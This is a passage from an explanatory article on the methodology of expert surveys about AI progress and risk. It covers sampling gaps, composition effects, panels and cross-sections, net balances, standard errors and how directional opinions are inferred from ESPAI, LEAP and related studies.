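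The best evidence against lilly's suspicion comes from respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. They had no obvious reason to seek out a survey about it, yet their median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar disaster was 5%, the same as for the whole sample.

Paying experts raised response rates only up to a point. AI Impacts offered payment to one random group of 1,003 people and none to another, and after seeing the response rates it offered everyone $50. Lilly proposed inviting fewer people and paying them $100 each. Grace replied that $100 had, if anything, lowered the response rate the year before. Lilly doubted this and asked whether the difference was statistically significant.

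AI Impacts argues convincingly that people with strong fears about AI did not produce the 5% median. In 2023, 95% of respondents reached the end of the survey, and AI Impacts calculates that the median would still be 5% even if everyone who left early or skipped the question belonged to the least worried part of the sample. But a median can be very stable when many people give the same round number, and a net balance is more sensitive to dropouts. If 100 people give a balance of +40 and five more, who would all have said "fall", drop out before the question, the balance with those five included would be +33. In the 2022 round, only 73% of respondents finished, which leaves much more room for error.

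### The missing company researchers

Analyzing replies can reveal little about people who were never invited. According to Portfolio.hu, ESPAI's authors warn that their 2024 sample probably under-represents researchers at frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced systems. These companies have published less and less at the venues where the survey finds people to invite. Their researchers who still publish may also be less likely to respond, since Christiano counts industry researchers among the groups with lower response rates.

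Other surveys have the same gap. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), a survey of researchers in AI safety and ethics, reports that its sample included too few industry researchers relative to their influence. Its organisers recruited participants at a conference and through their own contacts.

The gap probably makes a balance on the speed of progress too low, because people at these companies see unreleased systems and tend to expect a lot from them. The Anthropic figures suggest this, but they compare staff with the general public, so they don't measure how far company researchers differ from academics. High expectations also don't prove that company researchers are right. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that expert surveys may already include too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential, and people who chose to work at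 a frontier company may be even more optimistic.

### When the mix of respondents changes

Christiano also argued that non-response matters less when the aim is to track how opinions change over time. If a survey misses the same kinds of people in every round, its balance may always be 10 points too low but still rise and fall at the right times. However, if the mix of respondents changes between rounds, the balance may move even when opinions haven't.

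Suppose that company researchers have a balance of +60 on whether AI progress will speed up, and academics have one of +10. Nobody changes their mind between the two rounds, but fewer company researchers answer the second:

| | Company share | Academic share | Calculation | Total balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 40% | 60% | 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 10 | +30 |
| Round 2 | 20% | 80% | 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 10 | +20 |
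| Round 2 with round 1's shares | 40% | 60% | 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 10 | +30 |

The total falls by 10 points, and a newspaper could report that experts have become less confident. But the fall is a composition effect, meaning it comes from a change in who answered.

The last row shows the remedy, which is to calculate each group's balance separately and combine the balances with the same weights in every round. The weights are partly a matter of choice. Equal weights would give +35 in both rounds, which changes the level but still removes the false decline. The surveyor should choose the weights before seeing the results and publish them.

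Weighting makes the total less stable when a group is small. If the second round has 100 respondents, its 20 company researchers count for 40% of the weighted total. One of them switching from "rise" to "fall" then moves the total by 4 points, twice as much as without weights. Publishing the two groups' balances side by side, with the number of respondents in each, avoids this problem and lets readers apply their own weights. Neither remedy works if the makeup of a group changes. If frontier companies stop publishing and smaller firms take their place, "company researchers" will mean different people, even if their share stays at 40%.

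ESPAI made a change of this kind when it expanded from two venues in 2022 to six in 2023. The forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between those rounds, and the new venues could have caused the shift. Grace and colleagues checked this by separately examining the 58% of respondents who had published at the original two venues. Those respondents' opinions were very similar to those of the full sample, so the new venues probably don't explain the shift.

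### Asking the same people again

ESPAI is a repeated cross-section, in which each round invites whoever has recently published at its venues. LEAP is a panel, which questions the same people each time. A cross-section keeps up with the field as people join and leave, but it can only show how the overall distribution of answers has moved. If 15 of 100 experts switch from "rise" to "fall" while another 15 switch the other way, the distribution stays the same, and only a panel would show that 30 people had reversed their opinion.

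Panels lose members, however. In the Delphi study, only 214 of the 272 experts (79%) completed all three rounds, even though it lasted just three months or so. If the people who leave think differently from those who stay, the composition effect returns. Suppose that in a panel of 100, 55 people say "rise", 30 say "no change" and 15 say "fall". If 10 of those who said "no change" and 10 of those who said "fall" then leave, the balance jumps from +40 to +63 without anyone changing their mind. The surveyor can avoid mistaking this for a change in opinion by comparing rounds only among people who answered both, since the 80 who remain already had a balance of +63 in the first round. But those 80 no longer represent the original panel. Recruiting replacements helps, as long as the surveyor reports their answers separately at first.

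Answering the same questions repeatedly can also change people, an effect that survey researchers call panel conditioning. A panellist who expects another question about safety spending may start to follow the subject, and so become less typical of the experts the panel is meant to represent. Another may remember saying "rise" last time and repeat it to seem consistent. To detect this, a surveyor can ask a fresh group from the same professions the same question and compare its answers with the panel's.

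A small experiment at Harvard shows how much more researchers can learn by comparing each person's two answers than by comparing two group averages. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience of an event on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, who co-wrote the book, gave a short talk, Kestin put counterarguments to him, and the audience then asked questions. Before and after the event, people chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similar disaster if its developers were left largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both times.

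The median went from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which sounds as if the typical person had become much more worried. In fact 54 of the 89 chose the same range both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The average estimate rose by only about 6 percentage points. The less people already knew about the subject, the more likely they were to move up:

| Familiarity with the subject | People | Moved up | Moved down | Up minus down |
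|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +60 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +29 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +19 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | -20 |

The expert figure comes from two people, so it is weak evidence that experts react differently. Still, the total of +26 depends on how many newcomers were in the room.

Matching the answers also rules out one explanation for the rise, that less worried people left before the second survey. It can't show what the missing people thought, including the 40 who answered only the first time. The ranges also hide some changes. Moving from 41% to 59% counts as no change, while moving from 59% to 61% counts as a rise.

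The study also cannot separate the effect of good arguments from that of social pressure. People had just heard an author make his case, and they may have felt that a higher number was expected of them, although the poll was anonymous. They answered straight after the event, so it is unknown whether their new estimates lasted. They had also chosen to attend, and their median estimate before the talk was around 50%, compared with 5% for a similar question in the 2023 ESPAI. A second group that answered twice without hearing the talk would have shown how many people change their answer anyway, and a third survey a few months later would have shown how many attendees had returned to their original estimates.

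## What AI experts have said about direction

AI experts usually give probabilities and estimates, but readers can infer a direction, called an implied direction, by comparing numerical forecasts from two survey rounds. Some of the most quoted results are preferences rather than predictions. The table sorts the main questions by these distinctions.

| Question | Survey | What the answers are |
|---|---|---|
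| Did progress speed up during your career? | ESPAI | Directional, but about the past |
| Will progress speed up dramatically after HLMI? | ESPAI | Forecast, assuming that HLMI exists |
| How large will AI's impact be by 2040? (asked twice) | LEAP | Implied direction |
| Will AI make people better or worse at solving problems? | LEAP | Directional forecast |
| How likely is AI to cause human extinction? (asked repeatedly) | ESPAI | Implied direction |
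| How likely is a catastrophe, with and without mitigation? | Delphi study | Forecast under two conditions |
| Will AI lead to more jobs or fewer? | Pew | Directional forecast |
| Should safety research have a higher priority? | ESPAI | Preference |

### Capabilities

In the first ESPAI, in 2016, 65% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their career, 24% said it had been about equal and 11% said it had been faster in the first half, a net balance of +54. Grace and colleagues labelled the two ends of this scale "accelerating" and "decelerating". In 2023, most respondents again chose the second half. This question is the closest the surveys come to a balance on the speed of AI progress, but it is about the past.

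In ESPAI's questions about future acceleration, respondents assumed that HLMI exists and gave the probability that technological progress worldwide would then increase dramatically. The median was 20% for the first two years after HLMI and 80% for the first 30 years. If asked for a yes or no instead, the typical respondent would presumably have answered "no" for two years and "yes" for 30.

Those two medians did not change across the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, although the forecast date of HLMI moved 14 years earlier over the same period. The median probability that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions 30 years after HLMI rose from 50% in 2016 to 60% in the two later surveys.

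ESPAI respondents also judged an argument for an "intelligence explosion". The argument is that once AI systems do nearly all research and development, their improvements will speed up further improvements, and technological progress could become more than ten times faster in less than five years. Grace and colleagues stress that in each round a majority thought the argument at least about as likely as not to be correct. That majority includes respondents who gave the middle answer. The 2016 answers look more sceptical when this group is counted separately: 29% considered the argument likely or quite likely to be correct, 21% were in the middle, and 50% considered it unlikely or quite unlikely.

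Interviews help explain why people who agree about much else disagree about acceleration. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) report interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies and nine were academics. Seventeen of the 25 described a similar path, in which AI systems first speed up coding, then take over parts of a research project and finally run whole projects without people. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself.

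Nearly all of the interviewees would have said "rise" if asked about the level of capability. But in 16 of the transcripts, interviewees expressed doubts about explosive growth. Computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Fifteen interviewees distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and many of them expected that having ideas would be harder to automate. One doctoral student argued that most ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, and that even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell which is which. An AI system trained on typical examples may do no better.

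Interviewees' opinions differed greatly depending on where they worked. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers had watched systems improve up close and had seen earlier objections proved wrong. Sceptics replied that companies have a reason to exaggerate because they need investors. Some academics also admitted that talk of an intelligence explosion could damage a colleague's reputation, and some company researchers admitted that believers tend to leave universities for the companies. These explanations could all be true, and they make the shortage of company researchers in ESPAI's sample a particular problem for questions about acceleration.

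The counts from these interviews are approximate, because a single author devised the categories and the AI model Claude sorted the participants' positions for the charts. According to the paper's abstract, 17 of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for themselves. In the main text, half of the 20 people with a clear answer expected companies to keep such systems internal, and another six gave mixed answers.

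O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work as well as people. Someone who holds this view can still expect rapid progress from a different approach.

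LEAP is the best source on changes of opinion because the same people answer again. In its eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, panellists returned to a question from summer 2025 about AI's impact on society by 2040. They assigned probabilities to the levels of the Technological Richter Scale, which the writer Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by importance. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 ("of the century"), agriculture at level 9 ("of the millennium") and the rise of humans at level 10. The table gives the average expected level among people who answered both times. Superforecasters are people with an outstanding forecasting record.

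| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The Forecasting Research Institute reports this as an upward update, which is fair for the averages, but individual answers were much less uniform. Of the participants, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% moved up and 11% moved down by more than that, for a net balance of only +4. One level is five times the experts' average change, so counting anything within it as no change hides most of the smaller shifts. The averages suggest that more of those shifts went up than down.

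The institute also reports that the share of experts who considered "technology of the century" (level 8) the most likely level grew from 38% to 53%. This doesn't necessarily mean that expectations rose, because level 8 could have gained people from level 9 as well as from level 7. The direction is clearer for superforecasters, whose most common choice changed from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century". However, the question concerns AI's impact, which could grow because more people use AI even if the systems hardly improved.

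Some numerical forecasts show a direction after a single round because they can be compared with the current figure. In wave 8, the median expert expected the longest software task that AI completes with 80% success to grow from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which covers a wave from late 2025, the median expert expected the world's largest data centres to have a capacity of 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024. At least half of the experts gave a figure of 92 or more, so at least half expected a rise. The median doesn't show what the rest expected, so the balance could be anywhere from about 0 to +100.

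In the same wave, panellists forecast what share of new hires at 15 large technology companies would have no more than a year's experience. The share was about 7% at the time, down from 15% in 2019 and 2023, and the median expert's forecast for 2040 was 7.8%. The institute describes this as staying close to the current low. A respondent with that forecast could have chosen either "rise" or "no change" on a three-option question.

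### Risks

According to Portfolio.hu, the median answer to ESPAI's general question about human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Medians can jump like this because most people answer in round numbers. For example, if 52 of 100 experts say 5% and 48 say 10%, the median is 5% and the mean is 7.4%. If three of the 52 switch to 10%, the median rises to 10%, but the mean rises only to 7.55%.

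The previous pair of rounds shows why it is risky to infer a direction from a single question. Grace and colleagues report three averages for 2022 and 2023:

| Outcome | Mean in 2022 | Mean in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similar | 15.7% | 16.2% |
| People's inability to control AI causes extinction or similar | 20.5% | 19.4% |
| HLMI has an extremely bad long-run impact, such as extinction | 14% | 9% |

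The first two changes are too small to mean anything, since only about 150 people answered each of those questions in 2022. The third is based on 559 answers in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023. The share of people who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance also fell, from 48% to 38%. Fear of the worst outcomes was therefore probably flat or declining up to 2023, and probably rose somewhat in 2024.

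Portfolio.hu reports that, with the three versions of the extinction question combined, 51% of the 2024 respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%. Yet concern about more familiar dangers did not grow. The share who thought AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern was 86% in 2023 and 83% in 2024. For manipulation of public opinion, it was 79% and 77%. These drops may be due to chance, but they don't support the idea that researchers became more worried about everything.

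Most researchers surveyed in 2023 (68.3%) also thought that HLMI was more likely to have a good effect than a bad one in the long run. Most of them would have counted as optimists on a directional question with the answers "better", "the same" and "worse". Nearly half of the 68.3% nevertheless gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

Saeri and colleagues looked only as far as 2030 and asked about less extreme disasters. The experts in their Delphi study judged that, on the current course, 18 of 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of leading to a catastrophe, such as over a million deaths or over $100 billion in financial losses. With pragmatic mitigation, meaning reasonable measures that are worth their cost, five risks were still above 10%:

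- dangerous capabilities
- weapons and cyberattacks
- environmental harm
- inequality and unemployment
- centralisation of power

These are forecasts under two assumptions about what people will do. They support the claim that experts expect mitigation to lower risk, but counting the risks above a threshold is a crude way to measure by how much. The count drops a risk that falls from 11% to 9% but still includes one that falls from 60% to 11%. The experts didn't compare either scenario with the present, so their answers don't show whether risk is rising.

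The chance of at least one catastrophe depends on how much the 18 risks overlap. If each had exactly a 10% chance, the total would be about 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸) if the risks were independent, and 10% if all 18 described the same event. In the press release, GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the researchers caution against computing a total. Neil Thompson, one of the researchers, adds that the nuclear and aviation industries would consider such risks intolerable. That comparison is fair for the deadly outcomes, but a cyberattack that cost $100 billion would also count as a catastrophe here, even if nobody died.

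Jobs are one of the few subjects on which experts have answered a properly directional question. As reported earlier, Pew's experts were more likely to expect fewer jobs than more, with a net balance of -20. Yet PC Gamer's *'AI experts' disagree with the public about whether it's a good thing* reports that 73% of the same experts thought AI would be beneficial for jobs, compared with 23% of American adults. The two answers are consistent if AI reduces the number of jobs but improves those that remain. Quoting only one of them could make the experts look either optimistic or pessimistic. PC Gamer also remarks that people who present at AI conferences could be expected to think well of AI.

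Panellists in LEAP's eighth wave answered directional questions about people's abilities over the next 20 years. For experts, the institute's summary gives only the larger of the two opposing groups, but this still limits what the balance between them can be. For instance, if 72.7% said "better", at most 27.3% can have said "worse".

| People's ability to | Larger group of experts | Net balance lies between |
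|---|---|---|
| Solve problems | 72.7% "better" | +45 and +73 |
| Make difficult decisions | 58.3% "better" | +17 and +58 |
| Form meaningful relationships | 68.4% "worse" | -68 and -37 |

Experts expect AI to help people think but harm their relationships. The public also expects harm to relationships (66.7% say "worse") but is split on difficult decisions, with 36.9% expecting people to get better at making them and 39% expecting people to get worse.

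Pew and LEAP both asked about AI's overall effect on the United States over 20 years, and 56% of Pew's experts and 57.5% of LEAP's expected it to be positive. Only 17% of Pew's public sample agreed, compared with 42% of LEAP's, so the gap between experts and the public was 39 points in Pew's survey and about 15 in LEAP's. Public opinion may have changed between 2024 and 2026, or the answer options may have differed. People who agree to fill in long forecasting surveys are also probably unusually interested in technology.

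### Why 3% and half can both be right

O'Donovan and colleagues found that only 3% of AI researchers named existential risk, such as human extinction, when asked for their biggest worry about AI. In ESPAI, about half of the researchers gave extinction or something similar at least a 10% chance. The surveys took place within six months of each other in 2024, so a change of opinion is unlikely to explain the difference.

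The main reason is that the respondents did different tasks. Those in ESPAI gave a probability for an outcome named in the questionnaire. O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents were asked for only one thing and could write any answer in an empty box. A researcher might put the chance of extinction at 10%, some time in the distant future, and be nearly certain that AI is already spreading false information. That person could honestly write "misinformation" in the box, and would count towards ESPAI's half but not towards the 3%.

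ESPAI's results support this explanation. In the 2024 round, 83% of respondents thought false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 43% for AI causing a catastrophe. Researchers who had just been asked about extinction still ranked it below more ordinary dangers.

How the team sorted the answers matters less. They read 3,718 answers and assigned each to up to three of 51 categories. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). A separate category, "alignment and control", covers the fear that AI won't follow human values or instructions and accounted for 4%. Adding it to existential risk would give at most 7%. Some people who wrote about malicious use may also have had mass killing in mind, though the example quoted in the paper is from someone who explicitly wasn't worried about an AI going rogue.

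The samples also differed. O'Donovan and colleagues wrote to 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on a preprint site since 2020, including scientists from other fields who only use AI, whereas ESPAI surveys people who published at the leading AI venues. The team reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the questionnaire. The final analysis included 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited, which is why AI Impacts quotes a lower rate. The two surveys had no question in common, so it is impossible to tell how much of the contrast comes from the samples.

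O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to regard AI as a "normal" technology and that the 3% figure is a corrective to an excessive focus on distant dangers. Their data show clearly that extinction is not most researchers' main worry, but not that the other 97% dismiss it, because the result would be the same if they all considered it the second-greatest worry. ESPAI has the opposite weakness, since a respondent who writes "10%" may never have thought about the subject before and may not worry about it afterwards. AI Impacts' best defence is that the answers were consistent. According to its methodology FAQ, everyone who completed the 2023 survey answered two questions about outcomes of this kind, and all four wordings got similar answers.

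### Safety effort

The share of ESPAI respondents who thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority was 70% in 2023 and 72% in 2024, and it had been nearly as high in 2022. This steady majority means that any increase in priority between rounds was too small to satisfy most respondents, or that they came to want more than before.

Agreement weakens when the question is more specific. In 2023, respondents read a summary of the alignment problem by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that an advanced AI will do exactly what people ask for, which may not be what they want. A majority (54%) called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems. Someone who wants more safety research may therefore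 have in mind reducing bias or making systems easier to understand, rather than alignment. Researchers strongly agree that safety should come before speed when asked simply to choose between the two. In the survey of 475 AI association members, 77% put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of directly pursuing AGI.

Experts in the Delphi study also gave opinions about who should do the work, assigning most responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, "responsibility" combined how far someone ought to lead, whether they have the skills and resources, and how much they contribute to the harm. Only the first is a preference. Nearly all the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed favoured more transparency, such as compulsory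 reports on how far companies have automated their research. They were divided over "red lines", limits that should trigger a strong response from companies or governments if an AI system crosses them. One objection was that a limit precise enough to enforce may have little to do with the danger it is meant to prevent.

There appears to be no published survey in which AI experts said whether spending on safety research, or the number of people doing it, would rise or fall. The 72% who want more research are compatible with any balance of expectations from -100 to +100. If they all expect governments and companies to provide it, and everyone else expects no change, the balance would be +72. If they instead want more because they expect budget cuts, it would be -72.

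Field and colleagues' interviews come closest to a forecast. In 17 of the 25 transcripts, researchers feared that AI would develop faster than people's ability to understand or control it. This suggests that many of them would answer "fall" if asked how safety work's share of the total effort will change. But they were expressing a fear rather than a prediction, and capabilities could pull ahead even if safety budgets doubled every year.

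## Computing a net balance and seeing what it hides

ESPAI's question about the preferred pace of AI progress is convenient for showing the arithmetic because AI Impacts published the share of respondents who chose each of the five answers in 2023. Respondents stated a preference rather than a forecast, but the arithmetic is the same for both.

### Three formulas for one set of answers

AI Impacts reports that 675 people answered the question:

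| Preferred speed over the next five years | Much slower | Somewhat slower | Current speed | Somewhat faster | Much faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers | 4.8% | 29.9% | 26.9% | 22.8% | 15.6% |

The net balance and the diffusion index use only three groups, so we first merge the two "faster" answers into one group (38.4%) and the two "slower" answers into another (34.7%). The European Commission's formula for questions with five answers instead gives the moderate answers half weight.

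| Figure | Formula | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net balance | faster - slower | 38.4 - 34.7 | +3.7 |
| Diffusion index | faster + ½ current speed | 38.4 + 13.45 | 51.85 |
| Five-option balance | much faster + ½ somewhat faster - ½ somewhat slower - much slower | 15.6 + 11.4 - 14.95 - 4.8 | +7.25 |

The diffusion index of 51.85 adds no information, since it is 50 plus half the net balance of 3.7. The five-option balance also reflects the size of the change people expect. It is higher than the net balance because three times as many people chose "much faster" as "much slower", and those answers count in full.

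Both balances run from -100 to +100, but the same answers can produce different values. If everyone chose "somewhat faster", the net balance would be +100 and the five-option balance only +50. On the 2023 question about the priority of AI safety research, 2% answered "much less", 6% "less", 22% "about the same", 36% "more" and 34% "much more", which gives a net balance of +62 and a five-option balance of +47. If two surveys got these same answers but reported different balances, a reader comparing +62 with +47 could wrongly conclude that the respondents disagreed.

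Business surveys often weight answers before subtracting. Insee's *Balance of opinion* explains that France's statistics office accounts for each enterprise's relative size when it calculates the percentages, so a large manufacturer affects the balance more than a small workshop does. Expert surveys have no obvious equivalent to size. An analyst could weight researchers by how often others cite them, but a much-cited researcher is not necessarily a better forecaster. The simplest rule is to count each person's answer equally.

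Checking that the shares add up to about 100% is a useful first step. The 2023 ESPAI also asked whether users in 2028 will be able to know the true reasons for an AI system's choices. AI Impacts' summary page lists 5% for "very unlikely", 35% for "unlikely", 20% for "even odds", 15% for "likely" and 5% for "very likely", which adds up to 80%. In the journal article on the survey, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) give 26% for "very unlikely", which brings the total to 101%, a discrepancy that rounding can explain. Subtracting the two "unlikely" shares from the two "likely" shares gives a net balance of -20 with the summary page's figures and -41 with the article's.

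The published 2024 results on pace also add up to less than 100%. Portfolio.hu reports 34% for faster, 29% for the current speed and 34% for slower, a total of 97%. Rounding alone can't explain the three missing points. The most likely explanation is that some people chose "other", an answer that the team excluded from the 2023 figures. The balance is about 0 with or without these people, because the shares for faster and slower are equal.

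### How far a balance moves by chance

The balance fell from +3.7 in 2023 to about 0 in 2024. To judge whether opinion changed, a reader needs to know how much the balance would vary just because different people answered.

Each answer is scored +1 for "rise", 0 for "no change" and -1 for "fall". The average score is R - F, where R and F are the fractions of answers that are "rise" and "fall". The net balance is this average multiplied by 100.

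The variance of the scores, a measure of how widely they spread, equals the average of the squared scores minus the square of the average score. Squaring turns +1 and -1 into 1 and leaves 0 as it is, so the average squared score is R + F. The variance of one answer is therefore R + F - (R - F)². An average of n independent answers has a variance n times smaller:

Variance of the balance = [R + F - (R - F)²] / n

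The square root of this is the standard error, which is roughly how far the balance in a random sample typically lies from the balance in the whole population. In about 95% of samples, the distance is less than 1.96 standard errors.

For the 2023 question on pace, the numerator is 0.384 + 0.347 - 0.037², or about 0.73. The standard error is 3.3 points for the actual 675 answers, compared with 2.7 points for 1,000. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about -3 to +10. Because it includes zero, the net balance alone doesn't show whether the researchers whom ESPAI represents leaned towards faster or slower progress.

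The standard error depends on how many people answered the question, not how many took the survey. Using all 2,778 respondents to the 2023 round would give a standard error of 1.6 points, half the true figure. AI Impacts explains in its FAQ that it showed most questions to a random 5% to 50% of respondents so that it could ask more questions without making the survey longer. Because the assignment was random, the smaller group's opinions should differ from the larger group's only by chance.

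The next table applies the formula to other sample sizes, using the 2023 shares. The last column shows how large a change between two rounds has to be before chance would produce it less than one time in 20. It assumes that both rounds have the same number of answers, from different people.

| Answers per round | Standard error | 95% range | Change needed between rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.5 | ±17 | 24 |
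| 400 | 4.3 | ±8 | 12 |
| 675 | 3.3 | ±6 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 2.7 | ±5 | 7 |
| 2,500 | 1.7 | ±3 | 5 |

The change in a balance between two rounds has a larger error than a single balance because both rounds contribute error. Their variances add, so the standard error of the change is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors.

Portfolio.hu reports that the 2024 analysis covered 1,580 people, but not how many of them answered the question on pace. If the proportion was the same as in 2023, about 380 did, and the standard error would be about 4.2 points for 2024 and about 5.3 for the change. Even if all 1,580 answered, the standard error of the change would be 3.9. The drop of 3.7 points is smaller than one standard error in both cases, so it is not evidence that researchers became less keen on speed. To detect a change that small, ESPAI would need about 4,100 answers to this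 question in each round, more than the number of people who have taken the entire survey in any round so far.

In smaller surveys, even balances that look decisive are imprecise. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news article on the Cybernews poll of 103 researchers, reports that 48.5% expected AI to have a good long-term effect on humanity and 29.1% a bad one. The balance is +19, but its 95% range is about +3 to +36. The formula doesn't account for self-selection, so the true uncertainty is larger. The same is true of ESPAI, to a lesser extent.

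A panel, which questions the same people in each round, is much better at detecting change. Suppose that 100 experts give a balance of +40, with 55 saying "rise", 30 "no change" and 15 "fall". A year later, five of those who said "rise" say "no change", and the balance falls to +35. If the two rounds had questioned different people, the 5-point change would have a standard error of about 10 points and be indistinguishable from noise. But if the same 100 people answered both times, the analyst can calculate each person's change, which is -1 for five of them and 0 for the rest. The standard error is then only 2.2 points, because 95 people gave the same answer twice.

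### Agreement and deadlock can both give zero

Here are three groups of 100 experts with the same net balance:

| Rise | No change | Fall | Net balance | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 50 | 25 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 1 |

Everyone in the first group expects no change, while the last group is evenly split between the two directions, so half of its members will be wrong about the direction. A government that planned for no change because the balance was zero would be following the unanimous advice of the first group, but no expert in the last group would have given that advice.

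The simplest remedy is to publish the three shares. When there isn't room for all of them, as in a chart covering many questions, a measure of disagreement helps, such as the standard deviation of the scores shown in the table, √(R + F - (R - F)²). Anyone who has calculated the standard error already has this figure, since the standard error is the standard deviation divided by √n. The standard deviation ranges from 0, when everyone gives the same answer, to 1, when the experts split evenly between "rise" and "fall".

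For the 2023 question on pace, the disagreement is 0.85, so the balance of +3.7 reflects a division among the researchers, only about a quarter of whom wanted the current speed. For safety research, the disagreement is 0.63. The two figures are not fully comparable because a balance far from zero limits how much disagreement there can be. With a balance of +40, disagreement must lie between 0.49 and 0.92, and with a balance of +90, it can't exceed 0.44. The measure is most useful for comparing balances of similar size, or for following one question whose balance hardly moves. If a balance stays near 0 for three years while disagreement grows from 0.3 to 0.9, a community that expected no change has split into two opposing groups.

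### Strength of opinion

The net balance also counts mild and strong answers equally. Between 2023 and 2024, the share who wanted slower progress hardly changed (34.7% and 34%), but according to Portfolio.hu, the share who wanted it to be "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%. The "somewhat slower" share must therefore have fallen from about 30% to about 25%.

The rise in "much slower" is also less likely to be noise than the drop in the balance. If about 380 people answered in 2024, the rise of roughly 4 points is about two and a half times its standard error, whereas the drop in the balance is smaller than its own standard error. Picking the answer that moved most out of five will often turn up an apparent change by chance. Even so, the balance was the less informative of the two numbers here.

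The five-option balance partly fixes this. The shift from "somewhat slower" to "much slower" would have lowered it by about 2 points if nothing else had changed. The published figures don't show how the 34% who wanted faster progress in 2024 split between "somewhat faster" and "much faster". If they split in the same proportions as in 2023, the five-option balance fell from +7.25 to about +2.4, which is again a small enough drop that it could be chance.

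In the 2023 round, the five-option balance is +7.25. Its standard error is only 2.2 points, because it scores moderate answers closer to the middle, which reduces the spread. That balance is more than three standard errors above zero, while the other formula's +3.7 is about one. The same 675 answers therefore show either no clear preference or a fairly clear preference for speed, depending on the formula. A surveyor should choose the formula before seeing the results, or report both.

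### When almost everyone already says "rise"

Suppose that 97% of experts expect spending on AI chips to rise, 2% expect no change and 1% expect a fall, so the balance is +96. Over the next year, the experts double their estimates of how much spending will grow. The balance can rise by at most 4 points, and probably won't move at all, because people who already answered "rise" have no way to report that they now expect a larger one. If the experts instead lower their estimates, their expectations can weaken a great deal before anyone switches to "no change", and then the balance may drop quickly.

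As with the level of AI capabilities, the remedy is to set a higher threshold, such as asking whether spending will grow faster than last year, or whether it will grow by more than 50%. A pilot with a few dozen experts is enough to find a threshold that divides them. If about half choose each side, the balance has as much room to move up as down. But the threshold may need changing later, which interrupts the series. The surveyor should then ask both versions for at least one round, so that readers can see how the old balance relates to the new one.

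People can also misread a falling balance on a subject like this. If the balance on spending falls from +96 to +60, fewer experts expect spending to rise, but most still do, so a headline such as "Experts expect less spending on AI chips" would be wrong.

### A reference point that moves with the answer

ESPAI's question about the priority of safety research uses the word "currently", so its reference point can change from one survey to the next. The share who wanted a higher priority was 49% in 2016, according to Grace and colleagues, but it has been almost flat since 2022, at 68%, 70% and then 72%. The increase from 2016 to 2022 is about four times its standard error, even though only 167 people answered in 2016 and 263 in 2022. The change from 2022 to 2023 could easily be due to chance.

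Very different histories can produce a flat line on such a question. Suppose the world spends $100 million on safety research in the first year and doubles the amount every year. Suppose also that in the first year, 70% of experts want more spending. The table shows two imaginary versions of those experts. In one, they always want twice the current amount, perhaps because AI is becoming more powerful. In the other, they always want $1 billion a year.

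| Year | Actual spending | Share saying "more" if they always want double | Share saying "more" if they want $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 million | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | $200 million | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | $400 million | 70% | 70% |
| 4 | $800 million | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | $1.6 billion | 70% | 0% |

The answers are identical for the first four years, even though spending increased eightfold, and they give no sign that one of the two groups was almost satisfied. A campaigner could cite the steady 70% as proof that governments have ignored the experts, although spending grew exactly as fast as one might have hoped.

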